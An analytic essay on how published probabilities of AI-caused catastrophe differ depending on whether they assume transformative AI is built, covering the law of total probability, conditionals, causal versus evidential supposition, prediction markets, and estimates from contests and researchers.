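# Probabilities of AI catastrophe with and without the assumption that transformative AI is built

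## The two kinds of figure

AI researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have published many estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or something about as bad. The estimates come in two kinds. A *conditional figure* estimates the probability of catastrophe assuming that a very capable kind of AI exists. An *unconditional figure* doesn't make that assumption, so it is lower because nobody may ever build such AI. Both sound like answers to "how risky is AI?", but one person can consistently hold both, even when the conditional figure is several times the unconditional one.

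### The AI whose arrival is in question

The broadest common name for this very capable AI is *transformative AI*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained the term on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and defined it twice. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of these ways:

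- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The scale matters because people also use "transformative" for much smaller changes. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* describes writers who use the term for changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others who imply that existing systems already qualify. Open Philanthropy later published a short note to stress that it meant a much more extreme change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution". The relevant sense here is the larger one, a change on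 the scale of the industrial revolution, and a probability of catastrophe given AI on the scale of electricity has little bearing on it.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. It uses an economic working definition, under which AGI means systems that can do most of the paid work in many different fields at least as well as people.

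Surveys of AI researchers tend to use a third term, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), whose definition has changed. In an older definition, which Karnofsky quotes, HLMI can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...", and they told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. A machine could meet the older definition and still be far from meeting the newer one.

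Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the broadest of these terms. Anything that counts as AGI or HLMI would very likely be transformative, but a transformative system need not be either. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many ordinary human abilities. So a forecaster should consider transformative AI at least about as likely to arrive as HLMI.

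T is the event that someone builds transformative AI. Its probability, P(T), is the *chance of arrival*, either at any time in the future or by a stated date.

C is the event that AI causes a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss of similar severity from which humanity never recovers. The Black Death killed something like a tenth of the people then alive, but it would not count because the survivors' descendants rebuilt. A nuclear war in which AI played no part would not make C true, even if it ended civilisation.

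### Probability as a degree of belief

The coming century will happen only once, so a probability of C can't be an observed frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three meanings of the word "probability": how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is, and a physical property of systems in the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. An example of the physical sense is the claim that a radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years.

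Published figures for AI catastrophe are best read as degrees of confidence, which philosophers call *credences*. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a credence of about 0.8 that the number 37 bus goes to Waverley. The bus either goes there or it doesn't, and the 0.8 measures how sure the would-be passenger is. Someone with a timetable can reasonably have a different credence.

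One traditional way to make a credence precise is through betting. A person's credence in an event is 0.2 if 20 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This treats money as a stand-in for value, which is good enough for small sums. Nobody would survive to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, though people have made similar bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that a man in the UK bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not they ever place the bet.

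A *conditional probability* is a credence in one event on the supposition that another happens. The standard formula is a ratio:

P(C | T) = P(C and T) / P(T), provided P(T) is greater than 0.

The vertical bar means "given". For example, the probability that a die lands on 1 is 1/6. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a 1 rises to 1/3, because only 1, 3 and 5 are possible.

P(C | T) is the share of futures with transformative AI in which AI causes a catastrophe, with each future weighted by how plausible the forecaster finds it. Futures in which nobody builds transformative AI are excluded, and how much weight they had doesn't affect the figure. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 2% chance of ever being built can therefore consistently put P(C | T) at 90% without expecting a catastrophe.

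### Putting the discarded futures back

To get the unconditional figure, P(C), the forecaster has to count the discarded futures too. The rule for doing so is the *law of total probability*:

P(C) = P(T) × P(C | T) + P(not T) × P(C | not T)

This is a weighted average. The conditional figure is weighted by the probability that transformative AI is built, and P(C | not T) by the probability that it isn't. P(C | not T) is the *residual risk*, the chance of an AI catastrophe if transformative AI is never built.

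The residual risk is not zero because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, systems well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. An AI that helped a small group design a pandemic would not need to be good at most jobs. The residual risk also depends on how transformative AI is defined. On Karnofsky's rough definition, an AI that wiped out humanity would arguably count as transformative, since extinction is a bigger transition than the industrial revolution. The residual risk of extinction would then be zero by definition. It is a meaningful quantity only if T is defined mainly by what AI systems can do, which is closer to Karnofsky's detailed test.

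Some invented numbers show the rule at work. Say a forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 60%, the conditional figure at 20% and the residual risk at 1%. Then:

P(C) = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.120 + 0.004 = 0.124

The unconditional figure is 12.4%. Out of 1,000 equally plausible futures, 600 contain transformative AI, and 120 of those end in catastrophe. Of the 400 without it, 4 end in catastrophe, for a total of 124.

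The conditional figure is larger here, 20% against 12.4%, and a little algebra shows when that happens in general. Replace P(T) in the law with 1 − P(not T) and rearrange:

P(C | T) − P(C) = P(not T) × [P(C | T) − P(C | not T)]

The left-hand side is the gap between the conditional and unconditional figures. The right-hand side is the probability that transformative AI never arrives, multiplied by the amount its arrival would add to the probability of catastrophe. In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.076, the 7.6 points between 20% and 12.4%. If transformative AI might never arrive and catastrophe is more likely with it than without it, both factors are positive, so the conditional figure is larger.

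It is hard to construct a sensible view on which the second factor is negative, because C covers only catastrophes caused by AI. If C covered catastrophes from every cause, the factor could easily be negative. Someone who expects transformative AI to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars might think humanity's overall chance of catastrophe is lower if it is built, and their conditional figure would then be lower than their unconditional one.

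The gap between the two figures also shrinks as transformative AI becomes more likely to arrive. In the table, the conditional figure stays at 20% and the residual risk at 1%, and only the chance of arrival changes.

| Chance of arrival | Unconditional figure | Gap below the conditional figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 17.1 points |
| 30% | 6.7% | 13.3 points |
| 60% | 12.4% | 7.6 points |
| 90% | 18.1% | 1.9 points |
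| 99% | 19.8% | 0.2 points |

If the chance that transformative AI is built is 99%, the two figures are practically the same. People who think it almost inevitable therefore have little reason to say which kind of figure they are giving. But their listeners may think it much less likely, in which case the two figures can differ a great deal.

The classic argument that credences must follow this rule, even if they are only personal confidence, again uses bets. Suppose our forecaster keeps the three inputs above but carelessly gives 20% as the unconditional figure. They now regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe. By their own inputs, 12 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 only if the catastrophe comes in a world with transformative AI, and 0.4 cents for one that pays $1 only if it comes in a world without. A bookmaker sells them the first ticket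 and buys the other two from them, which leaves the forecaster down 7.6 cents. If there is a catastrophe, the forecaster wins $1 on the first ticket but owes $1 on one of the others, so they lose the 7.6 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, and it's a theorem that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to one. There are objections to drawing conclusions about rationality from this, but once a forecaster has settled on the three inputs, the unconditional figure follows by arithmetic.

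### "P(doom)"

In conversation, and often in print, people ask for someone's "p(doom)" instead of using this notation. The expression goes back at least to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the online forum LessWrong, and it spread widely in 2023. It has no bar to mark a condition, and people use it for both conditional and unconditional figures. Critics have called it unhelpful partly because it is often unclear whether the speaker was assuming AGI.

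*Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some meanings of the expression. It can be the unconditional probability that AI kills everyone within a given period, such as 5 to 10 years or 80 to 200 years. It can also be the probability that everyone dies shortly after AGI or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain), conditional on such AI existing. King mentions about ten other meanings.

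King also observes that people who don't say which meaning they intend can end up arguing about different questions. One person may doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can ever lead to AGI, which lowers their P(T). Another may doubt that a superintelligence would be hard to control, which lowers their P(C | T). A p(doom) given without explanation may reflect either doubt.

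The meaning of "doom" is as unclear as the missing condition. A reader replying to King imagines Alice, whose p(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose p(doom) is 5%. Both think it very likely that humanity will lose control of its future to AI, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't, which explains almost all of the 85-point gap between their figures. Another reader quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which makes Alice's usage look more standard.

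People who like the term "p(doom)" reply that most conversations have no room for a page of definitions, and that even a rough number separates those who see a serious danger from those who see almost none. That is a fair defence of much of the term's vagueness, but it works less well when people leave out whether the figure assumes transformative AI is built, because the same person can then fall into either group. For example, someone might think transformative AI has a 1% chance of ever being built, and a 50% chance of causing catastrophe if it is. Ignoring the risk of an AI catastrophe without transformative AI, their p(doom) is 50% if it assumes transformative AI is built and 0.5% if it doesn't.

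## What "if it is built" can mean

The sentence "if transformative AI is built, AI causes a catastrophe" has the same form as the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its probability depends on what "if" means. A sceptic might give transformative AI a 20% chance of ever being built and put the conditional probability of catastrophe, P(C | T), at 10%. For simplicity, this example and those below assume that the residual risk is zero. The sentence is 82% likely on one reading of "if" and 10% likely on another. On a third, the sceptic's two numbers aren't enough to determine its probability.

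### The "if" of logic textbooks

Logic textbooks count "if T, then C" as false when T is true and C is false, and as true in every other case. This is the *material conditional*. It amounts to "either nobody builds transformative AI, or AI causes a catastrophe", so it is true in every future without transformative AI. For the sceptic its probability is:

P(not T) + P(T and C) = 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82

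Almost all of the 82% comes from the 80% chance that transformative AI is not built. By the same rule, "if transformative AI is built, AI does *not* cause a catastrophe" has a probability of 0.80 + 0.18, or 98%, so the sceptic has to call both sentences likely. In the table, the conditional probability stays at 10% and only the chance of arrival changes.

| Chance of arrival | Material conditional | Conditional figure | Unconditional figure |
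|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 82% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

The less people believe in the technology, the more firmly they would have to agree that it will be catastrophic if it comes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrates this objection with an election. Someone thinks the Republicans will lose, and also rejects the idea that if they win they will double income tax. Nothing seems wrong with holding both opinions, but under the material conditional they are grossly inconsistent. People who reasoned that way couldn't tell believable claims about what would follow from an unlikely event from unbelievable ones. Suppose two people both give transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving, but one puts the probability of catastrophe if it arrives at 5% and the other at 95%. They disagree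 sharply about how dangerous transformative AI would be, yet their probabilities for the material conditional are 99.05% and 99.95%.

People still use the definition because it works well when they are certain. Suppose a bag holds two balls, and all you know is that at least one is red. You can conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second is, which agrees with the textbook rule. Mathematicians treat their premises as certain, so they rarely run into the definition's defects.

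Some philosophers also defend the textbook rule for ordinary speech. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, Lewis kept the rule for when a conditional is true but held that whether a speaker should assert it depends on a different quantity, P(C | T). In a later postscript, Lewis adopted Frank Jackson's explanation of why a speaker sometimes shouldn't assert a conditional that is probably true. On Jackson's theory, "if" signals that the speaker would still believe the conditional after learning that its first clause is true. The sceptic's confidence would drop from 82% to 10% on learning that someone had built transformative AI, so the sceptic shouldn't say the sentence even though it is probably true. Jackson's theory also explains why a person can sensibly say "Fred will not study, and if he does he still won't pass". The speaker adds the second half for listeners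 who think Fred might study.

The encyclopedia replies that people who expect the Republicans to lose disbelieve the sentence about income tax, and that nobody treats it as probably true but inappropriate to say. This dispute matters little to anyone collecting forecasts, since both sides agree that speakers use a plain "if" to convey a conditional probability.

### Supposing that someone builds it

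The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the second reading in 1929. He wrote that when two people argue about "If p, will q?" and both doubt p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. Philosophers now call this the *Ramsey test*. To apply it, the sceptic sets aside the 80% of futures in which nobody builds transformative AI. Catastrophe occurs in 2 of the remaining 20 percentage points, so the probability of catastrophe if transformative AI is built is 10%.

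Starting in 1965, Ernest Adams developed this into a theory of reasoning with conditionals. Its central claim, *Adams's thesis*, is that confidence in "if T, C" should equal the conditional probability P(C | T).

Bets show how this reading differs from the first. A ticket on the material conditional pays $1 even if nobody builds transformative AI, so the sceptic should pay 82 cents for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared a conditional to a bet that can be called off. If someone bets that a card will be a king if it is a club, and the card is a heart, the bet is off. A ticket of this kind on catastrophe refunds its price if nobody builds transformative AI. A price of 10 cents is fair for the sceptic, who expects to get back 8 cents in refunds (0.80 × 10 cents) and 2 cents in winnings (0.02 × 100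 cents).

In 1976 Lewis proved that we can't, in general, treat "C if T" as a proposition about the world and the sceptic's 10% as the probability that it is true. His proof starts by supposing that there is such a proposition, X, and that its probability equals P(C | T) for every reasonable set of credences, including the credences people have after learning something new.

1. Someone who learned that C is true would be certain of C on any supposition compatible with it. So P(X | C) = 1.
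2. Someone who learned that C is false would be certain that C is false on the supposition of T too. So P(X | not C) = 0.
3. By the law of total probability, P(X) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C) = P(C).

But X was supposed to have the probability P(C | T), so P(C | T) = P(C), and every conditional figure would have to equal the matching unconditional one. The sceptic's figures are 10% and 2%, and nothing is wrong with them, so there is no such X. Lewis called this a *triviality result* because the equality can hold only for someone whose credences leave open at most two incompatible possibilities. Anyone thinking about AI risk has at least three: no transformative AI, transformative AI with a catastrophe, and transformative AI without one.

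The proof requires someone to learn C, but if C is human extinction, nobody will be around to learn it. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) answered the general form of this objection, that not every proposition could be somebody's evidence. He showed that a similar contradiction follows from propositions that a person could learn, and that it also follows if evidence only shifts probabilities and never makes anyone certain.

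Lewis accepted that these proofs don't rule out the possibility that "if T, C" expresses a different proposition for each person, depending on what else they believe. Robert Stalnaker had proposed a theory that could be developed this way, but then proved that under that theory the equality fails for some propositions even within a single person's beliefs. *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* (Fitelson 2019) defends Adams's thesis differently, arguing that Lewis's proofs assume too strict an idea of what makes a constraint on credences a requirement of rationality. One can also accept the proofs and keep the thesis by denying that conditionals can be true or false.

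On that last view, which seems the easiest to apply to forecasts, the sceptic's 10% is the ratio of the probabilities of two ordinary events, "T and C" and "T", rather than the probability of a third event. If nobody ever builds transformative AI, no fact will show whether the 10% was a good or bad forecast, just as de Finetti's bet on the king has no winner when the card is a heart.

### Observing and bringing about

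There are two ways to suppose that something happens. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates them with Alice, who works in an office with a fire alarm and thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a fire. If she supposes that the alarm goes off, as though she had heard it, her probability of a fire rises to 3.2%. If she supposes instead that something sets the alarm off regardless of whether there is a fire, the probability stays at 0.5%, because alarms don't cause fires. The probability of an evacuation is 98% on both suppositions, because the alarm prompts her colleagues to leave.

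Philosophers call the first kind of supposition *indicative* or *evidential* and the second *subjunctive* or *causal*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(C | do(T)) for the second, meaning the probability of C when an outside intervention makes T happen. To calculate it, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, deletes every arrow that points to T, and sets T to true. This leaves the probabilities of T's causes unchanged, and only its effects change.

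An invented example shows how far the two can differ for AI. In it, half of all possible worlds are reckless, with a 90% chance that someone builds transformative AI and a 40% chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. In the other half, which are careful, those chances are 30% and 10%. A forecaster doesn't know which kind of world this is. The table counts what happens in 1,000 equally plausible worlds.

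| | Reckless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Someone builds transformative AI | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Catastrophes if every world had to build it | 200 | 50 | 250 |

The unconditional probability of catastrophe is 195 in 1,000, or 19.5%. If the forecaster learns that someone has built transformative AI, 600 worlds remain, and 195 of them end in catastrophe, so P(C | T) is 32.5%. If an intervention instead makes someone build it in all 1,000 worlds, 250 end in catastrophe, so P(C | do(T)) is 25%.

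The last two figures differ because the building of transformative AI is evidence about what kind of world this is. Reckless worlds are three times as likely to build it, so a forecaster who learns that it has been built raises the probability of a reckless world from 50% to 75%. The conditional figure is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 10%, or 32.5%. An intervention builds the AI in careful and reckless worlds alike, so the probability of a reckless world stays at 50% and the result is 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 10%, or 25%. Both calculations assume a 40% risk in reckless worlds and a 10% risk in careful ones, so the 7.5-point difference comes entirely from the forecaster's higher probability that the builders are reckless.

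The difference can also go the other way. Perhaps reckless worlds tend to have an early accident and ban the technology, while careful ones keep developing it. If the chances of building it are swapped, so that reckless worlds build it 30% of the time and careful worlds 90%, P(C | T) falls to 17.5% while P(C | do(T)) is still 25%. The two probabilities are equal if both kinds of world are equally likely to build it, or if it is equally dangerous in both.

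The causal figure assumes that the 10% risk applies to all careful worlds, including the 350 that would not have built transformative AI if left alone. But careful developers might have a low rate of catastrophe because they build only when their tests go well. If so, forcing the other 350 worlds to build would remove that protection, and the true causal figure would be above 25%. The question of what would happen if "someone" built transformative AI doesn't specify who builds it or what safeguards they drop to do it.

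English grammar helps somewhat to distinguish the two suppositions. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is an inference from the evidence, and almost everyone accepts it. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is about how events would have gone, and many people reject it. Sentences about the future are harder to classify. Some theorists group "if they build it, it will kill us" with the "did" sentences, and others group it with the "would" sentences. *Supposition and Choice* explains that evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, differ on which kind of supposition to use when choosing.

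### Conditional prediction markets

The same distinction has caused a long argument about prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. A conditional market is a market version of de Finetti's called-off bet, in which all trades are refunded unless a specified condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose policies, which he calls *futarchy*. People would bet on how well things will go if a policy is adopted and if it isn't, and the government would choose the option with the better expected outcome according to the prices.

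Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that conditional market prices measure P(A | B), while a policymaker wants P(A | do(B)). Suppose a market prices the chance of nuclear war, conditional on Donald Trump ordering the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger that fighting between US and Russian forces might escalate. They would also reason that a president who gives that order is in a belligerent mood and may do other dangerous things. The price would include both considerations, and nobody could separate them from the price alone. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same criticism in 2015 with an example about a presidential election. In the example of reckless and careful worlds, suppose traders know all the probabilities but not which kind of world they live in. A market on catastrophe, conditional on transformative AI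 being built, should then settle at 32.5 cents. Someone who read that price as P(catastrophe | do(build)) would overestimate the risk by 7.5 percentage points.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson replies that the two kinds of estimate differ only if whoever makes the decision acts on information that the prices don't yet contain. If traders in the example knew they were in a reckless world, the conditional and causal figures would both be 40%, and in a careful world both would be 10%. The figures differ in the example because the developers' recklessness affects what they do and traders can't see it. Hanson would therefore let insiders trade, announce when the decision will be made, and where possible use the prices to make it directly.

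Dynomight answers that following the prices doesn't remove the problem. A reader named Bolton Bailey tested one of the blog's thought experiments with real traders. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Bailey flipped whichever coin had the higher price at the close and refunded bets on the other. The traders knew they would learn which kind of coin B was a day before the close. Before then, they priced B far above A, even though A was more likely to land heads. This was sensible because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back.

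In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that these prices are badly biased, but says this is because new information comes out after traders set prices and before someone decides. The closing prices were right once the truth about coin B was out. To avoid that sequence, he advises running a new market just before each moment when a decision could be made.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can remain even then. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders expect such a proposal to pass only when the economy is strong, so tickets conditional on approval would trade high, and the proposal would pass even though the bull does slight harm. Letting insiders trade doesn't help here, because the hidden information is spread among the traders. The example depends on traders sharing the belief that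 approval is a sign of a strong economy, and the article accepts that they might believe the reverse. It shows that the bias is possible when prices decide, but gives only circumstantial evidence that the bias is common.

Both sides agree that random decisions would help in principle, but the effect depends on how they are used. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. This would stop the same share of projects in reckless and careful worlds. Three quarters of the remaining projects would still be in reckless worlds, so the estimate for worlds that build the AI would stay at 32.5%. Hanson acknowledges that this remedy fixes only the estimate conditional on *not* making the change. If a coin flip decided whether to build the AI in 5% of all worlds, the estimate for worlds that build it would fall slightly, to 32.2%. A market that paid out only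 when the coin had decided would give the causal figure of 25%. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that this last design is easy to manipulate, because a rich trader can push up a price that officials will act on while risking money only in the few cases that pay out.

The remedies are mostly unavailable for transformative AI. Companies and governments will not let a market price or a coin flip decide whether to build it, and they know things about their own plans that traders don't. So Dynomight's criticism applies almost fully to conditional markets on AI catastrophe. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided people treat the prices like observational statistics and weigh them sceptically alongside other information.

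### How people answering a survey are likely to read it

The evidence is mixed on whether Adams's thesis describes how people judge conditionals. If it did, it would settle part of this question. *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals* (Sikorski, 2022) finds that many studies support the idea that people judge the probability of "if A, C" by the probability of C given A, but that recent experiments partly undermine those results. A review by da Silva reports experiments by Igor Douven and Sara Verbrugge in which neither Adams's original thesis nor some weaker versions of it accurately described which conditionals people find acceptable.

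These experiments test how people react to "if" sentences. A survey can avoid much of the difficulty by telling people to assume that the AI exists and then asking how likely a catastrophe is. This is close to asking them to carry out the Ramsey test. Few respondents would probably use the material conditional after that, because it would require someone who thought transformative AI had a 1% chance of arriving to answer 99% or more, however safe they expected the AI to be.

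It is much less clear whether respondents suppose evidentially or causally. "Assume that someone has built it" sounds like a report of something that has happened, and a respondent who took it that way would ask what the world must have been like for this to happen, which is the evidential reading. It would be easier to picture today's companies and governments, add a very capable AI, and imagine what comes next, which is closer to the causal reading. Without interviews, I can only guess which reading respondents used, and a single survey may well contain both.

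The ambiguity matters least for people who are nearly sure that transformative AI is coming. If someone were certain to build it in both reckless and careful worlds, learning that it had been built would be no evidence about which kind of world this is, and both readings would give 25%. People who think it unlikely to be built would have to revise their view of the world the most on learning that it had been, so the ambiguity matters most for them. A survey could separate the readings by asking respondents both how likely a catastrophe would be if they learned that someone had built transformative AI and how likely it would be if someone built it in the world as they now believe it to be.

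## Further assumptions inside the condition

Forecasters who give a probability "given AGI" usually assume more than that AGI exists. They may also assume that it arrives by a certain date, that it is built in a particular way, or that nobody interferes. Sometimes they write these assumptions into the question, but sometimes they mention them only when asked.

The law of total probability shows which way an addition pushes the number. Let A be the extra assumption, for instance that transformative AI arrives by 2070. Then:

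P(C | T and A) − P(C | T) = P(not A | T) × [P(C | T and A) − P(C | T and not A)]

This is the formula for the gap between conditional and unconditional figures, applied within the futures that contain transformative AI. An extra assumption raises the figure if catastrophe is more likely in the futures it keeps than in those it removes, and the effect grows with the share of futures removed. Narrowing the *outcome*, by counting only some kinds of catastrophe or only those before a certain date, can't raise the figure.

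### Two contests with a 2070 deadline

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. One question was how likely it was, "conditional on AGI being developed by 2070", that people would lose control of AGI and that humanity would die out or permanently lose most of its potential as a result. The fund estimated 15% and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate to 7% or 35%. It also estimated a 20% chance that AGI would be developed by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. A footnote attributes the figures to Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, rather than the whole team. FTX soon went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

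Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor contest in 2023, which asked for the probability of "an existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system", again given AGI by 2070. The judges' own answers ranged from roughly 5% to 50%. The contest drew 135 submissions (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

The deadline applies to the arrival of AGI, and the catastrophe may come later. Excluding futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 raises the figure if early AGI is more dangerous, perhaps because people have had less time to prepare. Beckstead's other answers give a rough idea of the size of the effect. He described a yearly probability of AGI arriving that falls steadily over the century and is about twice as high at the start as at the end. A straight line of that shape fits both of his dated figures and puts the chance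 of AGI by 2070 at about 41%, so roughly three in ten of the AGI futures he expected by 2100 come after the deadline. If AGI were half as dangerous in those futures, removing the deadline would lower the 15% to about 12.7%.

The Future Fund's definition of AGI also pushes the figure up slightly. AI met the main test if it changed the world as much as programs that could do any job for $25 an hour or less would. But AI that caused human extinction counted as AGI automatically, however narrow its abilities. In the earlier example with 1,000 futures, counting the 4 catastrophes without transformative AI as AGI catastrophes would raise the conditional figure from 20% to 20.5%.

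Restricting the outcome to "loss of control", by contrast, lowers the probability. The Future Fund was also worried that a few people might use advanced AI to seize lasting power, and the 15% excludes that risk. One team that entered the 2023 contest tried to estimate how much the restriction matters. It started from a 26% chance of some AGI-related catastrophe given AGI by 2070, then divided that figure by whether people had lost control of the AI and whether humanity could recover.

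| Given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never recovers | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity recovers | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The team's answer to the contest question was therefore about 6%, but its figure for all existential catastrophes from AGI was about 12%. The other 6 percentage points cover cases such as people using an AI they still control to engineer a pandemic. The split depends on the team's guesses about a tree of scenarios. One reader doubted the pandemic part, finding it unclear how an AI-made pandemic would differ from those that existing defences are meant to stop. The team acknowledged that it should have talked to some researchers.

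Another entry, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, gave about 90%. But its author told a reader that they were "reasonably optimistic" that people could just stop building AGI, which would prevent the catastrophe. All of these estimates assume the same deadline, so most of the spread from 5% to 90% probably comes from disagreement about how hard AGI would be to control.

### The ten years after arrival

In a 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of someone building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Christiano gave a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by the end of those ten years. Because the ten years start when the AI is built, neither figure is tied to a calendar date.

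The 46% is a sum of three parts:

- 22% for AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people end up governing the world. Most people die in only half of this, 11 points.
- 9% for most people dying in other ways, for example in a more destructive war.
- 15% for other permanent mistakes during a period of very fast technological change, such as creating a lasting dystopia.

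A ten-year limit on the outcome can only lower a probability. It barely lowers the one for takeover, because Christiano thinks almost all of that risk falls within the ten years. But the 46% also includes disasters that have little to do with AI except that they happen soon after it arrives. Christiano wouldn't say that people killed by some other new technology in those years had died "from AI". Using the 46% as P(C | T) therefore requires deciding how many of the 24 points beyond takeover to count.

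It's also unclear whether the figures are conditional. "Within ten years of building powerful AI" could mean "assuming someone builds it", or the forecast could include the chance that it gets built, and the post gives no separate probability for that. The difference is small for someone who thinks powerful AI is nearly certain to be built. It may also be smaller than the noise in the numbers. Christiano said to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", and they could be 33% one day and 66% the next.

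### Superintelligence built with present methods

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They describe a superintelligence as exceeding every human at almost every mental task. Their claim depends on how the AI is built, as well as on whether it is built. Kraus (2025) quotes it in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

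The claim does not include a probability. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a response to a blogger's review of the book, stresses that the claim is about what would happen, and that the book doesn't argue for any particular level of confidence. Still, a plain "if" sentence like this one normally conveys a high conditional probability.

The clause about methods excludes futures in which people build superintelligence in some safer way or understand it much better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of superintelligences would come from something like present methods and carry a 60% risk of catastrophe, and the rest would carry a 10% risk. The overall risk is then 60% with the clause and 45% without it.

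The clause also affects which objections count against the claim. Kraus says the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. On the last question, Kraus suggests earlier AI systems might help with safety research, or alarming incidents might push governments to act. If either led to a much better understanding of AI, the condition would no longer be met. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about superintelligence built with present methods even if, for these reasons, nobody builds it that way.

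The number of futures the clause removes depends on what "current techniques" covers. On the book's website, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* leaves open whether minor adjustments to today's techniques would be enough to reach it. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, readers argue over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. One commenter says the leading companies have already replaced the original version with newer methods. If the clause covers these newer methods too, as "anything remotely like" suggests, it removes fewer futures and raises the figure less.

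*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends that people give one probability of doom if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, and another for the overall risk. A commenter objects that developers will use different techniques by the time they can build a superintelligence, so the first figure could be far too high as a forecast. The commenter expects people to keep quoting it as a forecast anyway.

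### Companies left alone

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted a question from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues about how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They added an instruction to assume that "companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

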